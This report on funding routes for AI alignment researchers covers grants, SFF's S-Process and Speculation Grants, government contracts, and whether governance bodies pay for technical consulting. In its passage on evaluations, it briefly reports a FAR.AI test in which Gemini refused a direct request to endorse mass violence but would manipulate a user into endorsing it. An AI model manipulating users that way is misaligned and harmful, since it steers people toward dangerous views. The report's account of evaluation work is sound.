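A personal grant is the simplest choice for one person planning a few months of work. BlueDot Impact, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) and the GTR AI Safety Fund all pay individuals. The researcher doesn't have to found an organization, but has no employer and must handle tax, insurance and equipment alone.

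According to Convergence Analysis, a US nonprofit that researches AI safety and sponsors outside teams, a sponsor signs an agreement with the researcher, holds the funds, provides contracts, and pays salaries and expenses. It also files the returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. Sponsors charge for this work. A hypothetical 8% fee would leave $92,000 of a $100,000 grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) cannot recommend money to an individual without a sponsor, so an independent researcher must have a sponsorship agreement before applying. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that this arrangement is common. David Lorell's research received a recommendation of $230,000 through Lightcone Infrastructure, and James Payor's received one of $202,000 through the Good Forever Foundation. Another sponsor, Ashgro, is the receiving charity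 for eight of the listed grants, including one it shared with MIRI.

Founding an organisation makes more sense once the work needs several employees. SFF funds charities in any country the US does not consider an adversary. It funds companies in the US, UK, Canada and Australia, and sometimes elsewhere on stricter terms. A group that isn't sure it will still exist in a year can start under a sponsor and put off the legal work.

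### Matching the request to a funder

The table compares the main routes as of 1 November 2026. Most of it comes from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and the SFF sizes come from the fund's 2025 list.

| Route | Size of grant | Time to a decision | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grant | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | Small projects, events, travel |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grant | Usually $20,000 to $200,000 | 12 days on average | People moving into full-time safety work |
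| BlueDot Seed Grant | $20,000 to $200,000 over 6 to 12 months | About 4 weeks | New projects and organisations |
| Manifund, public proposal | Up to $500,000 | Can be days | People willing to pitch in public |
| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | Mostly $25,000 to $150,000 | About a week | The same |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First reply within 21 days (target) | Individuals and young organisations |
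| Transformative AI Fund | Mostly $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer | Individuals and new projects |
| SFF Speculation Grant | $10,000 to $520,000 in 2025 | A week at the fastest, no limit | Charities, companies and sponsored projects in a hurry |
| SFF main round | $16,000 to $2.0 million in 2025 | About 5 months from the deadline in 2026 | The same, if they can wait |
| Project Tailwind (Coefficient Giving) | $200,000 to more than $200 million | Not published | Founders of new organisations |

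A researcher who needs $60,000 for six months of work can apply to several funders, most of which should answer within two months. A group of four that needs $500,000 has fewer options, but it could apply to SFF or to the lowest tier of Project Tailwind, which covers $200,000 to $2 million. Coefficient Giving opened Tailwind in September 2026 for founders of organisations that address catastrophic risks from AI. Tailwind has no deadline, though Coefficient says it may stop taking submissions if too many arrive.

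The decision times come from the funders, and an average of five days gives little indication of how long the slowest cases take. EA Funds, which runs TAIF, declined to promise response times when it launched the fund in August 2026. It has since stated six to eight weeks, but warns on the application form that replies are taking longer.

A funder may offer the right amount of money soon enough but not support the researcher's subject. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* prioritizes catastrophic risks from advanced AI and expects to make only a few grants on topics such as whether AI systems could be sentient. BlueDot accepts AI safety proposals for its Seed Grants, but the ten projects it has publicly requested are all in biosecurity. Proposals on Manifund are public, so other funders the researcher might approach next can read them.

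### Writing the proposal

BlueDot estimates that its Rapid Grant form takes about 15 minutes and the forms for its two larger grants about 45. GTR wants a proposal of one to three pages and a CV. SFF's form is much longer. *SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by an evaluator in SFF's 2026 round, says the form puts off promising applicants. A commenter used to the US National Institutes of Health, whose applications can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's a lot easier.

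Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's process, replied that a shorter form would attract more low-effort proposals, which would compete with careful ones for attention. That is plausible, but the essay suggests that evaluators can't use most of what applicants write. SFF asked them to spend one hour glancing at the top of 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. The essay's author thinks he read none in full, and says evaluators often worked from AI-written summaries. SFC says evaluators had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form an opinion on only 50.

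An applicant should therefore put the project, the people and the sum in the first few lines. The proposal should also state the applicant's runway (how long their current money will last) and what other funders have promised, since according to the essay, evaluators pay too little attention to both. It helps to divide the budget into increments, showing what the first $50,000 would buy and what the next $50,000 would add, because evaluators in SFF's system have to put a value on each increment.

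On most forms, funders ask whether they may share the application with others. Agreeing has little downside unless the work is sensitive. When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed, its managers passed pending applications to another funding round, Lightcone Commons, but only if the applicant had given permission. Applicants are also better off writing in their own words, because Coefficient automatically filters out Tailwind submissions that appear AI-generated.

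### The S-Process

SFF decides its main grants through the S-Process, short for "simulation process". In 2026 it used twelve part-time evaluators, called recommenders. Six worked on the main track, three on the freedom track and three on the fairness track, but all of them could judge any eligible application.

For each applicant they evaluate, recommenders draw a curve showing the value of one more dollar given what the applicant already has. The curve normally slopes downwards, because the first $100,000 may keep a project running while the fifth $100,000 pays for something optional. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn and allocates each one's money where their curves show the highest value.

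Suppose one recommender has $150,000 to place and likes two projects, A and B. They value the first dollar to A at 1, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $200,000. They value the first dollar to B at 0.6, and this falls steadily to zero at $300,000. The algorithm gives A the first $80,000, since up to that point A's next dollar is worth more than B's first. It then gives $20,000 of the remaining $70,000 to A and $50,000 to B, which keeps the value of the next dollar equal for both projects. A ends with $100,000 and B with $50,000, and one more dollar to either would be worth 0.5. If another recommender had already given A money, A's next dollar would be worth less from the start and B would get more.

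The recommenders meet, vote on which disagreements to discuss, argue about the results and redraw their curves. The funder also draws curves, but for recommenders instead of applicants, to show how much he values following each one's judgement. Those curves determine how much money each recommender controls, though the funder can adjust the final amounts. SFF also creates a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves are the average of everyone's, so that a project many people moderately like can still receive some money.

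This system doesn't require agreement. In 2025, $1.561 million of MIRI's $1.607 million recommendation came from the freedom track and only $46,000 from the main track. FAR AI, by contrast, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the synthetic average. The system has a real advantage over a committee that votes, because an unusual project needs only one or two enthusiasts whom the funder trusts, even if everyone else is indifferent.

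The curves can fail to reflect what a recommender believes. According to the essay, one experienced recommender's curves at first implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and he changed them after a colleague objected. A recommender who thought he might be the person described said the choice made more sense in context but agreed with the criticism overall. Applicants can't predict what they will get, because the funder sets the total budget and each recommender's share only at the end.

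Part of the announced sum may also be conditional. Since 2025, applicants can take some of their funding as a matching pledge, which SFF pays only as other donors give, and those who do so get a higher evaluation. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended that year, or 28%. FAR AI's $919,000 consisted of $200,000 it had already been awarded and a $719,000 matching pledge. To collect the whole pledge, it would have to raise about $240,000 from other donors if SFF paid $3 for each dollar they gave, or $1.44 million if SFF paid 50 cents.

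Projects that narrowly miss out on a grant have another chance at funding. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund again published recommendations beyond what Tallinn had paid for, hoping other donors would fund them.

### Speculation Grants

SFF's main round is slow. The 2026 deadline was 22 April, SFF published its recommendations on 30 September, and it expected to pay by the end of the year. Someone who missed the deadline by a day would wait about 17 months for results from the next round, if it followed a similar calendar.

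Speculation Grants are meant to get some money out sooner. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 people, called Speculators, who can each approve grants from a budget of typically $400,000. One Speculator's approval is enough to make a grant. According to SFC, Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, and most recipients have the money within a month of approval.

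A Speculation Grant is an advance on the main round. If the round's final recommendation is larger than the advance, SFF pays the difference. Otherwise, it pays nothing more. In 2025 John Wentworth had $200,000 in Speculation Grants and a final recommendation of $258,000, so he was due another $58,000. James Payor had $210,000 and a recommendation of $202,000, so he was due nothing more but could keep the extra $8,000.

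Speculators have a reason to choose well, because their later budgets depend on how the next round's recommenders value their grants. In SFF's own example, Alice has $200,000 to allocate and approves a grant of $50,000, which leaves her with $150,000. The next round's recommenders decide that the grant was as valuable as $33,000 put to the best use in that round. If Tallinn sets the payout at three times that value, Alice's budget rises by $99,000 to $249,000. This budget is the amount of SFF's money that she may direct, and none of it belongs to her.

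This rewards Speculators for guessing what the next recommenders will like, so a project rejected in the main round because its subject was unpopular may also be hard to fund through the fast route. Alice can still back an unpopular project if she is willing to let her budget shrink.

An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of entering the main round. The same form covers both, and applicants can leave blank the question about why they need money quickly. SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, but this is almost no guide to an applicant's chances, because most applications without one were never evaluated. Applying early gives Speculators more time to approve a grant, which they can do for the current round until two weeks after its deadline.

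### Government grants

Governments offer larger sums on narrower terms. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an international fund launched in 2025 that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. Recipients could also get cloud computing and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers, which a small philanthropic fund would struggle to provide.

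The project has both public and private backers, including British, Canadian and Australian government bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders. It is closed to applications, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer more academic grants. In the US, AI Forge, a programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities about $1.5 million over one year for research on interpretability, control and related subjects. Abstracts for its second cycle are due on 6 November 2026.

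The paperwork is the main argument against public grants. A survey of Australian researchers found that a proposal took 34 working days on average. A US survey of astronomers and psychologists found that a proposal took 116 hours of the lead researcher's time and 55 hours of their collaborators' time. At a salary of $100,000, or about $400 per working day, 34 days cost $13,600. If one proposal in ten succeeds, each award costs $136,000 in labour. That is about 9% of an AI Forge award and would use up all of most TAIF grants. Applicants for European Union research grants also have to assemble partners in several countries, and they sometimes wait a year for an answer.

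Supporters of public grants reply that the first proposals shape what officials later expect. If alignment researchers don't apply, governments may spend their early AI safety budgets on weak or unrelated projects and then judge later applicants by that standard. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens in this field. A stronger argument for public grants is that they don't depend on the same few rich donors.

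This route suits people who already have an institution. A professor with a grants office can share the paperwork with staff who do it every month. An independent researcher is usually ineligible, and would do better to join a university group's proposal than to spend seven weeks writing one. Applicants may also be tempted to change their research to fit the call, but an alignment researcher gains little by winning money for other work.

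### Payment, reporting and renewal

An approved grant may not be paid, as the FTX Future Fund's recipients learned in 2022. SFF describes its recommendations as non-binding and warns that it may not complete some of them if payment proves difficult or time-consuming. It is safer for researchers to wait until they have received the money before resigning from a job or hiring an assistant.

Funders usually attach few conditions. Nearly every grant on SFF's 2025 list is for general support, though some of that support is limited to a named project or person's research. By default, SFF requires recipients to publish their work openly and release software under permissive licences, but it makes exceptions where openness would defeat the purpose, as with hardware designed to reveal tampering. TAIF lists its grants in a public database unless it and the recipient agree that the work needs privacy.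 If there is a sponsor, it keeps the accounts and is responsible for how the money is spent.

Renewal causes more trouble than reporting. A researcher on a six-month grant who plans to renew through TAIF, which says it decides within eight weeks, has to apply by the end of the fourth month. To leave time to try a second funder after a rejection, they have to apply about two months into the grant, when they may have no results to show. SFF's main round takes six to eight months, so a researcher who wants to use it to renew a six-month grant has to apply before the grant begins.

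Gaps between grants lower a researcher's income. Someone who earns $50,000 for six months of funded work and then waits two months for the next grant is paid at a rate of $100,000 a year while funded, but averages $75,000 a year if this pattern repeats. EA Funds notes that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job that does less good. The people most likely to leave are probably those with the best alternatives, or those with children and no savings.

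A successful grant doesn't ensure the next one. SFF requires a fresh application every round and changes its recommenders, so the person who championed a project last year may be gone. According to the essay, nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from year to year. This keeps a closed circle from shutting out newcomers, but researchers have to prove themselves again to strangers.

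A larger organisation can protect itself by having several funders, which someone living on one grant at a time can't do. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says that a mix of funders lets the group offer long-term positions and withstand changes in the funding environment. It names five main supporters for 2025. One of them, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, has announced no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down, which is the kind of event the mix is meant to absorb.

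### When the funder closes or changes its rules

The LTFF was for years the obvious place for an independent researcher to apply, and it made more than 820 grants worth nearly $35 million before it closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the managers' statement, attributes the closure mostly to the managers having other work that they thought would do more good. By then, other funders were also making many small grants. The fund was not short of money this time, and still held roughly three times what it had paid out in all of 2025.

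The statement's author, speaking personally, adds that some of the grants they were most excited about created legal or reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and the author came to consider only what the centre could comfortably handle. Applicants could not have known that this was why a proposal moved slowly.

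TAIF took over much of the LTFF's role, and the managers gave it about $0.9 million to start with. At the LTFF's lifetime average of roughly $43,000 per grant, that would pay for about 21 grants, a small fraction of the number the LTFF used to make in a year. TAIF is trying to raise more, and it has a full-time head, which may make it quicker and more reliable than a team of part-time managers. None of its grants were public by 1 November. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it cannot rely on its earlier evaluation of the LTFF to judge TAIF.

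SFF stayed open in 2026 and gave far more than it had planned, but its rules became uncertain while applicants were waiting. The evaluator's essay describes confusing eligibility policies, some of which aimed to stop advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money. Another recommender said SFF had asked him to hold off writing about his main concern until it had a final policy in September, five months after the deadline.

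On 9 September SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. The first rule is easy to apply to most research, but the second requires predicting how the public will react, so an applicant could break it without meaning to.

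SFC also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. SFC says the panel had no decision-making power, and that earlier SFC messages wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants.

On 3 October SFF withdrew its grant recommendation for John Wentworth, three days after announcing it. The fund said it had learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It had already paid him a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. A researcher who had started spending because of the announcement would have been in trouble.

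A funder is entitled to choose whom it supports, but SFF did damage by settling its rules after people had spent weeks applying. Its critics don't dismiss the fund, and the essay's author considers it substantially better than nothing, guessing that its grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Applicants elsewhere face smaller versions of the same problem. In September 2026 Coefficient closed its career grants and sent applicants to BlueDot. The Future of Life Institute is not accepting applications for its PhD fellowship this autumn while it reconsiders the programme.

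### Freedom to choose the question

A grant lets a researcher work on a question that nobody else has asked. EA Funds argues that accepting applications from anyone finds projects that no funder would have thought to request, and it expects many of its best grants to go to such projects. It also expects most of its grants to achieve little, with a few large successes making up for the rest. A funder who accepts those odds can support a researcher whose idea will probably fail.

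General support matters most for theory, where it would be hard to write a contract that fixed in advance what the researchers should deliver. If researchers on general support find halfway through that their original question was a poor one, they can usually change direction, because no client is waiting for the answer. SFF's 2025 list includes two general support grants for this kind of work: $165,000 for technical research by a network of people working on agent foundations, and $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program.

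## Judging whether governance organisations would pay for technical expertise

Researchers can also support themselves through technical consulting, which means answering a client's technical question for a fee, under a contract that fixes the work and the price. Possible clients include governance organisations, meaning the think tanks, nonprofits, and government and international bodies that work on rules and policy for AI.

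*Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?*, a forum post written soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, called this idea "Governance Consultation as a Service". Its author thought many politicians were overwhelmed by a problem they had little technical understanding of, and were getting free advice from experts with no time to spare. The author guessed that many of these politicians would pay for a proper service, but named nobody who had offered to.

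Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a potential client, had already made a more detailed case in *EA needs consultancies* (2021). He described four services that organisations in effective altruism might buy: analyses that help the client make a decision, projects such as running a prize, ongoing services such as vetting job applicants, and loans of staff for a few months. He argued that consultancies work in other industries because each client's needs rise and fall while the total across many clients stays fairly steady. The firm can therefore keep permanent staff whom no single client could keep busy.

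For consulting to be a good way of paying for alignment research, five things have to be true:

1. Governance organisations have technical questions that they cannot answer themselves.
2. Alignment researchers can answer those questions better than the alternatives.
3. The organisations have money and will pay for advice that they now get free.
4. The work leaves time for research, or feeds it.
5. Payment will not bend the answers.

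If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. The answer varies by client, since all five could hold for a regulator with a budget while most fail for a think tank with six employees. If payment does bias the consultant's answers, consulting is harmful, because the client acts on a wrong answer that an expert has endorsed.

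### Questions about thresholds and tests

Several AI laws use a compute threshold, which imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that lawmakers like these thresholds because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous models in advance. Anyone drafting such a rule needs to know whether a developer could stay below the threshold and still end up with a powerful model.

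One way to do so is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Suppose a law covers models above 10^25 FLOP, and a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 1%. The total is then 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP, still about 9% below the threshold, even if the model is now much better at something dangerous. Counting fine-tuning towards the total therefore does almost nothing to close the loophole.

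*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four other options for developers, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using much more computation when the finished model answers questions, known as inference. It finds that every existing threshold regime counts training computation and ignores inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. It also points out that a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. The size of this loophole depends on methods that AI companies are still improving, so a policy team has to keep reassessing it.

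To apply the EU's AI Act, the European Commission had to decide when a fine-tuned model counts as a new one, and it sought outside help. The JRC (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, reports that a pool of outside experts developed methods for classifying general-purpose models between September 2024 and June 2025. One of the resulting studies, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), proposes judging a modified model by how its behaviour has changed. Another report in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* covers how to measure training computation and check what developers declare.

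The Commission settled on a simpler rule in its guidelines. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a business that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a general-purpose model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training resources. In the example above, the threshold would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, over thirty times what fine-tuning typically needs. Most fine-tuning therefore doesn't trigger these duties, however much it changes the model.

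Governance organisations also need to know what an evaluation can show. An evaluation tests what a model does under particular conditions. If a model refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test, a standard statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true failure rate at about 1%, but only for requests like those in the test. In *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the donor adviser Founders Pledge describes a test by FAR.AI in which Google's Gemini refused a direct request to endorse mass violence but would manipulate a user into endorsing it. A regulator who saw only the direct test would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

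These examples are good evidence that regulators need help with technical questions, but weaker evidence that organisations would pay for it, because anyone can read a published answer for free. Once someone has publicly explained how fine-tuning gets round a threshold, a think tank doesn't have to commission the same explanation. Organisations are most likely to pay for answers to questions specific to them, such as how a developer might evade the wording of an unpublished draft, or whether a regulator's own test would miss a particular danger.

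### Alignment researchers and their competitors

Alignment researchers train models, look for ways to make them misbehave and argue about what the results mean. This work gives them an obvious advantage on questions about evaluations, but much less of one on questions about disease, law or the design of public bodies. Many governance questions involve several of these subjects at once.

The Commission's largest purchase so far shows this mixture. In February 2026, FAR.AI won a three-year contract to help the AI Office assess whether models make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks easier. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI shares the work with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors supply further expertise. SecureBio (2026) calls this its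 second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Conventional contractors also win this kind of work. CAISI chose Signature Science (2025), a company with expertise in biological and chemical threats, to build tests of what models know about those subjects, with a ceiling of $3 million for all orders. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, won another part of the same EU tender, on risks to society (*AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*). It had worked for the AI Office before, and an alignment researcher bidding for the first time would have had to compete with that experience.

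Governments can also hire technical people instead of buying their time. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff before its full powers took effect in August 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The European Commission (2026) then advertised for more people on one-year contracts, extendable to six years in total. Muehlhauser wanted loans of staff because he couldn't hire a good analyst for only two months, and a one-year contract partly solves that problem for the AI Office.

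Nonprofits have a large supply of potential recruits. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, an advertisement for people to start new organisations, reports that GovAI's fellowship attracts nearly 20,000 applications a year and takes just over 100 people. Few of the rejected applicants will be experienced alignment researchers, but a think tank that needs a competent technical generalist for years has little reason to pay a consultant for each question when it could hire someone.

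Hiring doesn't remove the need for outsiders, though. In October 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology bought a review of the UK AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods from SaferAI for £63,542.92, according to its notice *Justification* (DSIT, 2025). The institute is one of the strongest technical teams in any government, but hiring more staff could not have given it an outside view of its own methods. SaferAI submitted the only tender, and the department justified the direct award by citing an absence of competition "for technical reasons".

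Muehlhauser thought consultants often struggle to understand a client's goals well enough to be useful, because they lack the background an employee picks up over time. A wrong detail or judgement call can make even high-quality work useless to the client. He suspected that this might permanently limit consulting to a fairly small set of services, at least within effective altruism.

The Commission's fine-tuning rule illustrates the difficulty. It uses a company's share of the training computation to decide whether a modified model is new. A small company can estimate that share without running experiments, and a court can check the result. A researcher might think a change in behaviour is the right test, since behaviour causes the harm. If the researcher didn't know that the client needed a rule that was easy to apply and check, they could give a correct answer that no lawyer would put into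 a guideline.

Muehlhauser's remedy was to talk to the client in detail before starting, though he recognised that it is hard to get that conversation without having already done work similar to what the client wants. He gave a research grant to Rethink Priorities partly because one of its researchers had already written useful reports following up on questions from Muehlhauser's own work. Researchers who have published on compute thresholds or evaluations are in a similar position, since a regulator can read their work before contacting them.

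### Who has paid since 2021

The essay offered real but narrow evidence of demand. Muehlhauser guessed that Open Philanthropy alone would want more analysis than Rethink Priorities and several new competitors could supply. He would probably have commissioned enough AI governance work to occupy more than ten full-time researchers, if the quality held up. For the other three services, he thought new consultancies needed clearer evidence that demand was large and steady. Colleagues told him they often wanted such help, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at two Cambridge research centres, expected significant demand there for some of it.

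These were statements of interest, mostly from employees of one rich grantmaker, and Muehlhauser himself wished he could pay someone to do proper market research. A grantmaker that wants help choosing grants is also a different kind of client from a think tank that wants a technical opinion. The best evidence of demand for technical advice on AI policy is more recent and comes from governments.

The biggest purchase is the EU's, which is worth €9.08 million and split into six parts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. In the tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (European Commission, 2025), five parts cover particular risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents. The tasks match Muehlhauser's categories surprisingly well, although he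 was writing about different clients.

The British government's institute runs the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. In an arrangement close to a loan of staff, the government contracted Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, to find, employ and pay the technical specialists who write the report. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) gives the contract's value as £720,000 for about ten months.

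| Service | Demand in Muehlhauser's essay | Something a government has bought since |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | More than supply could meet, from Open Philanthropy alone | SaferAI's review of the British institute's methods |
| Projects | Substantial for some kinds at Open Philanthropy, unclear elsewhere | Risk workshops and new evaluation tools for the AI Office |
| Ongoing services | Two or three clients might justify a full-time role | Regular briefings for the AI Office on new models and incidents |
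| Loans of staff | Two a year for Muehlhauser himself, each of two to four months | Specialists employed through Mila to write a report |

Together with CAISI's $3 million ceiling, these contracts come to roughly $15 million, much of it spread over several years. That is less than 1% of the $1.85 billion the main philanthropic funders were expected to give in 2026 alone. Governments will have made other purchases, but the known ones would support perhaps a few dozen people. Much of the money also goes to specialists in other subjects.

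The known contracts would also have been hard for a newcomer to win. The Mila contract, like SaferAI's, was awarded directly, without competition. The department justified it mainly by the role of Mila's Yoshua Bengio, whom ministers had already appointed to chair the report. In both cases the buyer knew whom it wanted before it wrote the contract. This suggests that demand depends heavily on reputation, and that governments that buy expertise may not buy it from a newcomer.

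Governments also still get some advice cheaply. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to help enforce the AI Act (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, European Commission, 2026). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025), panel members receive a fee only when the AI Office requests a task and the Commission appoints them to lead it or contribute. The Commission can appoint up to three people for each task, so most members may be unpaid at any given time. Members can also warn the AI Office about a dangerous model on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no fee for this.

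The panel competes with consultants, but it also gives its members experience that could help them get paid work later. Its members include Pacchiardi and another researcher who studied modified models for the JRC, according to the University of Cambridge. They also include Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Muehlhauser had quoted on the demand for such services. National authorities can also ask panel members for help, and under Article 69 of the EU AI Act they may have to pay for it. At least in Europe, then, governments have accepted that expert advice costs money, although they set the price.

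Donors sometimes cover costs that the client might otherwise pay. Founders Pledge argues that CAISI, the British institute and the AI Office need outside expertise to do their basic jobs. But in the first half of 2026 it directed $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to the research group Apart for evaluations of manipulation that the AI Office would use. These grants were about 60% of the money it directed to frontier AI in that period. FAR.AI was also a subcontractor on the AI Office's manipulation contract. Founders Pledge says the nonprofits needed money before the August enforcement deadline. This may mean that the contract fee was too small or would arrive too late, or that the donors wanted more work than the contract covered.

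There is little comparable evidence that governance nonprofits buy technical advice from alignment researchers. The nonprofits with the strongest technical staff mostly appear as sellers. SaferAI works for both the Commission and the British government, and GovAI is a subcontractor on FAR.AI's biological and chemical risk project. GovAI also considers the lack of expert-backed draft standards on frontier AI a significant obstacle in the field. It proposes to help someone found an organisation to write them, starting with about $150,000 from partner funders, rather than buy them from a consultant.

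As of late 2026, it seems reasonable to conclude that governments will pay for technical expertise, usually from people they already know, but nobody has shown that nonprofits will. A researcher could test the nonprofit market with little effort by offering one narrow piece of work to five or six organisations for a fee. Interest alone is a poor guide, since a director can easily call an idea useful without being willing to pay for it. Muehlhauser suggested that someone who has produced good samples, spoken to clients and still gets no paid work should consider doing something else.

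### What client work does to research

Consulting supports research directly when a client pays for something the researcher wanted to study anyway. FAR.AI's contract includes adversarial testing of frontier models, which is close to FAR.AI's earlier work. The client also brings a practical problem and sometimes access to information that outside researchers lack.

Other parts of the work are further from research. Under the tender notice, contractors would run workshops, write a reporting template and give regular briefings, which are useful to the AI Office but teach an alignment researcher little. They would also provide evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. Developers could train their models to pass a published test, so the privacy is justified, but it means that other researchers can't build on those tools. The tender also includes testing on demand, which is hard to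 fit around long stretches of theoretical work.

According to GovAI, many testing organisations turn down requests to test models below the frontier before release because they lack capacity. GovAI thinks the leading ones may be right to refuse, because the work could detract from their research. These refusals are some of the better evidence of unmet demand, but they also suggest that the organisations best able to do the work expect it to compete with research. GovAI proposes a separate organisation that would run well-understood tests at scale, mostly using tests that others had built.

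Commenters on the 2023 post raised a similar objection. One thought the profitable parts of alignment were not the parts that people worried about the big picture most needed to work on. Another called government consultation a great business for people with the right skills, and very likely better than earning to give. But this commenter would still prefer someone to work on the basic problem of building a friendly AI, even if they were only a third as productive at that as at running the business.

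The experience of one interpretability researcher in the same discussion supports the worry about which parts sell. Around 2023, they pitched interpretability as a service to a venture capital firm and to start-up programmes including Y Combinator, and were told their ideas weren't far enough along. They had recently spent 24 days of focused work understanding a network with a single layer, while paying customers would want to understand commercial models many times larger. They also hadn't found a good first customer, and concluded that they could probably contribute more through independent research than by running a company. Tools have improved since then, but basic research still often has no client until it has succeeded.

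Whether consulting leaves more or less time for research depends on what the researcher would do without it. Someone who could get a two-year grant loses research time with every contract, but someone who would otherwise leave the field because their grant has run out may gain half a working week of research by spending the other half on clients. The second case was probably more common in 2023, when money was short, than in 2026. It still applies to people who work on subjects that the large funders dislike and who have a skill that a governance client wants.

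### When the client lives on the same donors

A more basic objection is that many governance nonprofits depend on the same donors as alignment researchers. If a donor gives a think tank $500,000 and the think tank pays a researcher $40,000 for advice, the researcher is better off, but the field still has $500,000. If the researcher then no longer needs a $40,000 grant from that donor, the donor can fund someone else, but the total doesn't change.

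Muehlhauser's advice makes this circulation more likely. He suggested that organisations without the budget to try consultants ask for the money in their next grant proposal. The think tank would then request $540,000, and the field would gain only if the donor wouldn't otherwise have spent the extra $40,000 on AI safety. A donor with a fixed annual budget for the field would probably have spent it there anyway, in which case the fee brings in no new money and creates another contract to negotiate.

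The shared donors also weaken the protection that a consultancy should get from having many clients. Muehlhauser warned against letting one client commission more than 90% of the work, because the consultancy would then face much the same dependence it was meant to avoid. If Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supports eight of a consultant's ten nonprofit clients, one change in its priorities could remove most of the consultant's income, and perhaps their chance of a grant in the same year. Consultants whose clients relied on the Future Fund would have been no safer than its grantees when FTX collapsed in 2022.

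The objection is largely correct about the amount of money for nonprofit clients, but it doesn't apply to governments. The €9.08 million for the EU tender came from a public budget, so no AI safety donor had to give up another grant to provide it. Fees from AI companies can also bring in new money, and companies have reason to buy. GovAI mentions that alumni of its programmes founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations and training environments for frontier AI companies.

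Public money won by an alignment group is not always additional funding for the field, however. If FAR.AI had not bid, the Commission would probably have given the work to another group. The field would have received about the same amount if that group was another alignment nonprofit. If it was a general consultancy, FAR.AI's bid brought the field money that would have gone elsewhere, and perhaps gave the Commission better tests. SaferAI's £63,542.92 was more clearly additional, since the British government said only one supplier could do the job.

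Taking money from AI companies also restricts which other clients a researcher can accept. During their two-year term, members of the EU's scientific panel may not have a contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. In June 2026 the AI Office began consulting on how independent and well qualified outside evaluators of the riskiest models should be, according to *Call for participants* (European Commission, 2026). Someone who takes an early contract from an AI company may therefore find it harder to advise the regulator later, even if the contract never influences their findings.

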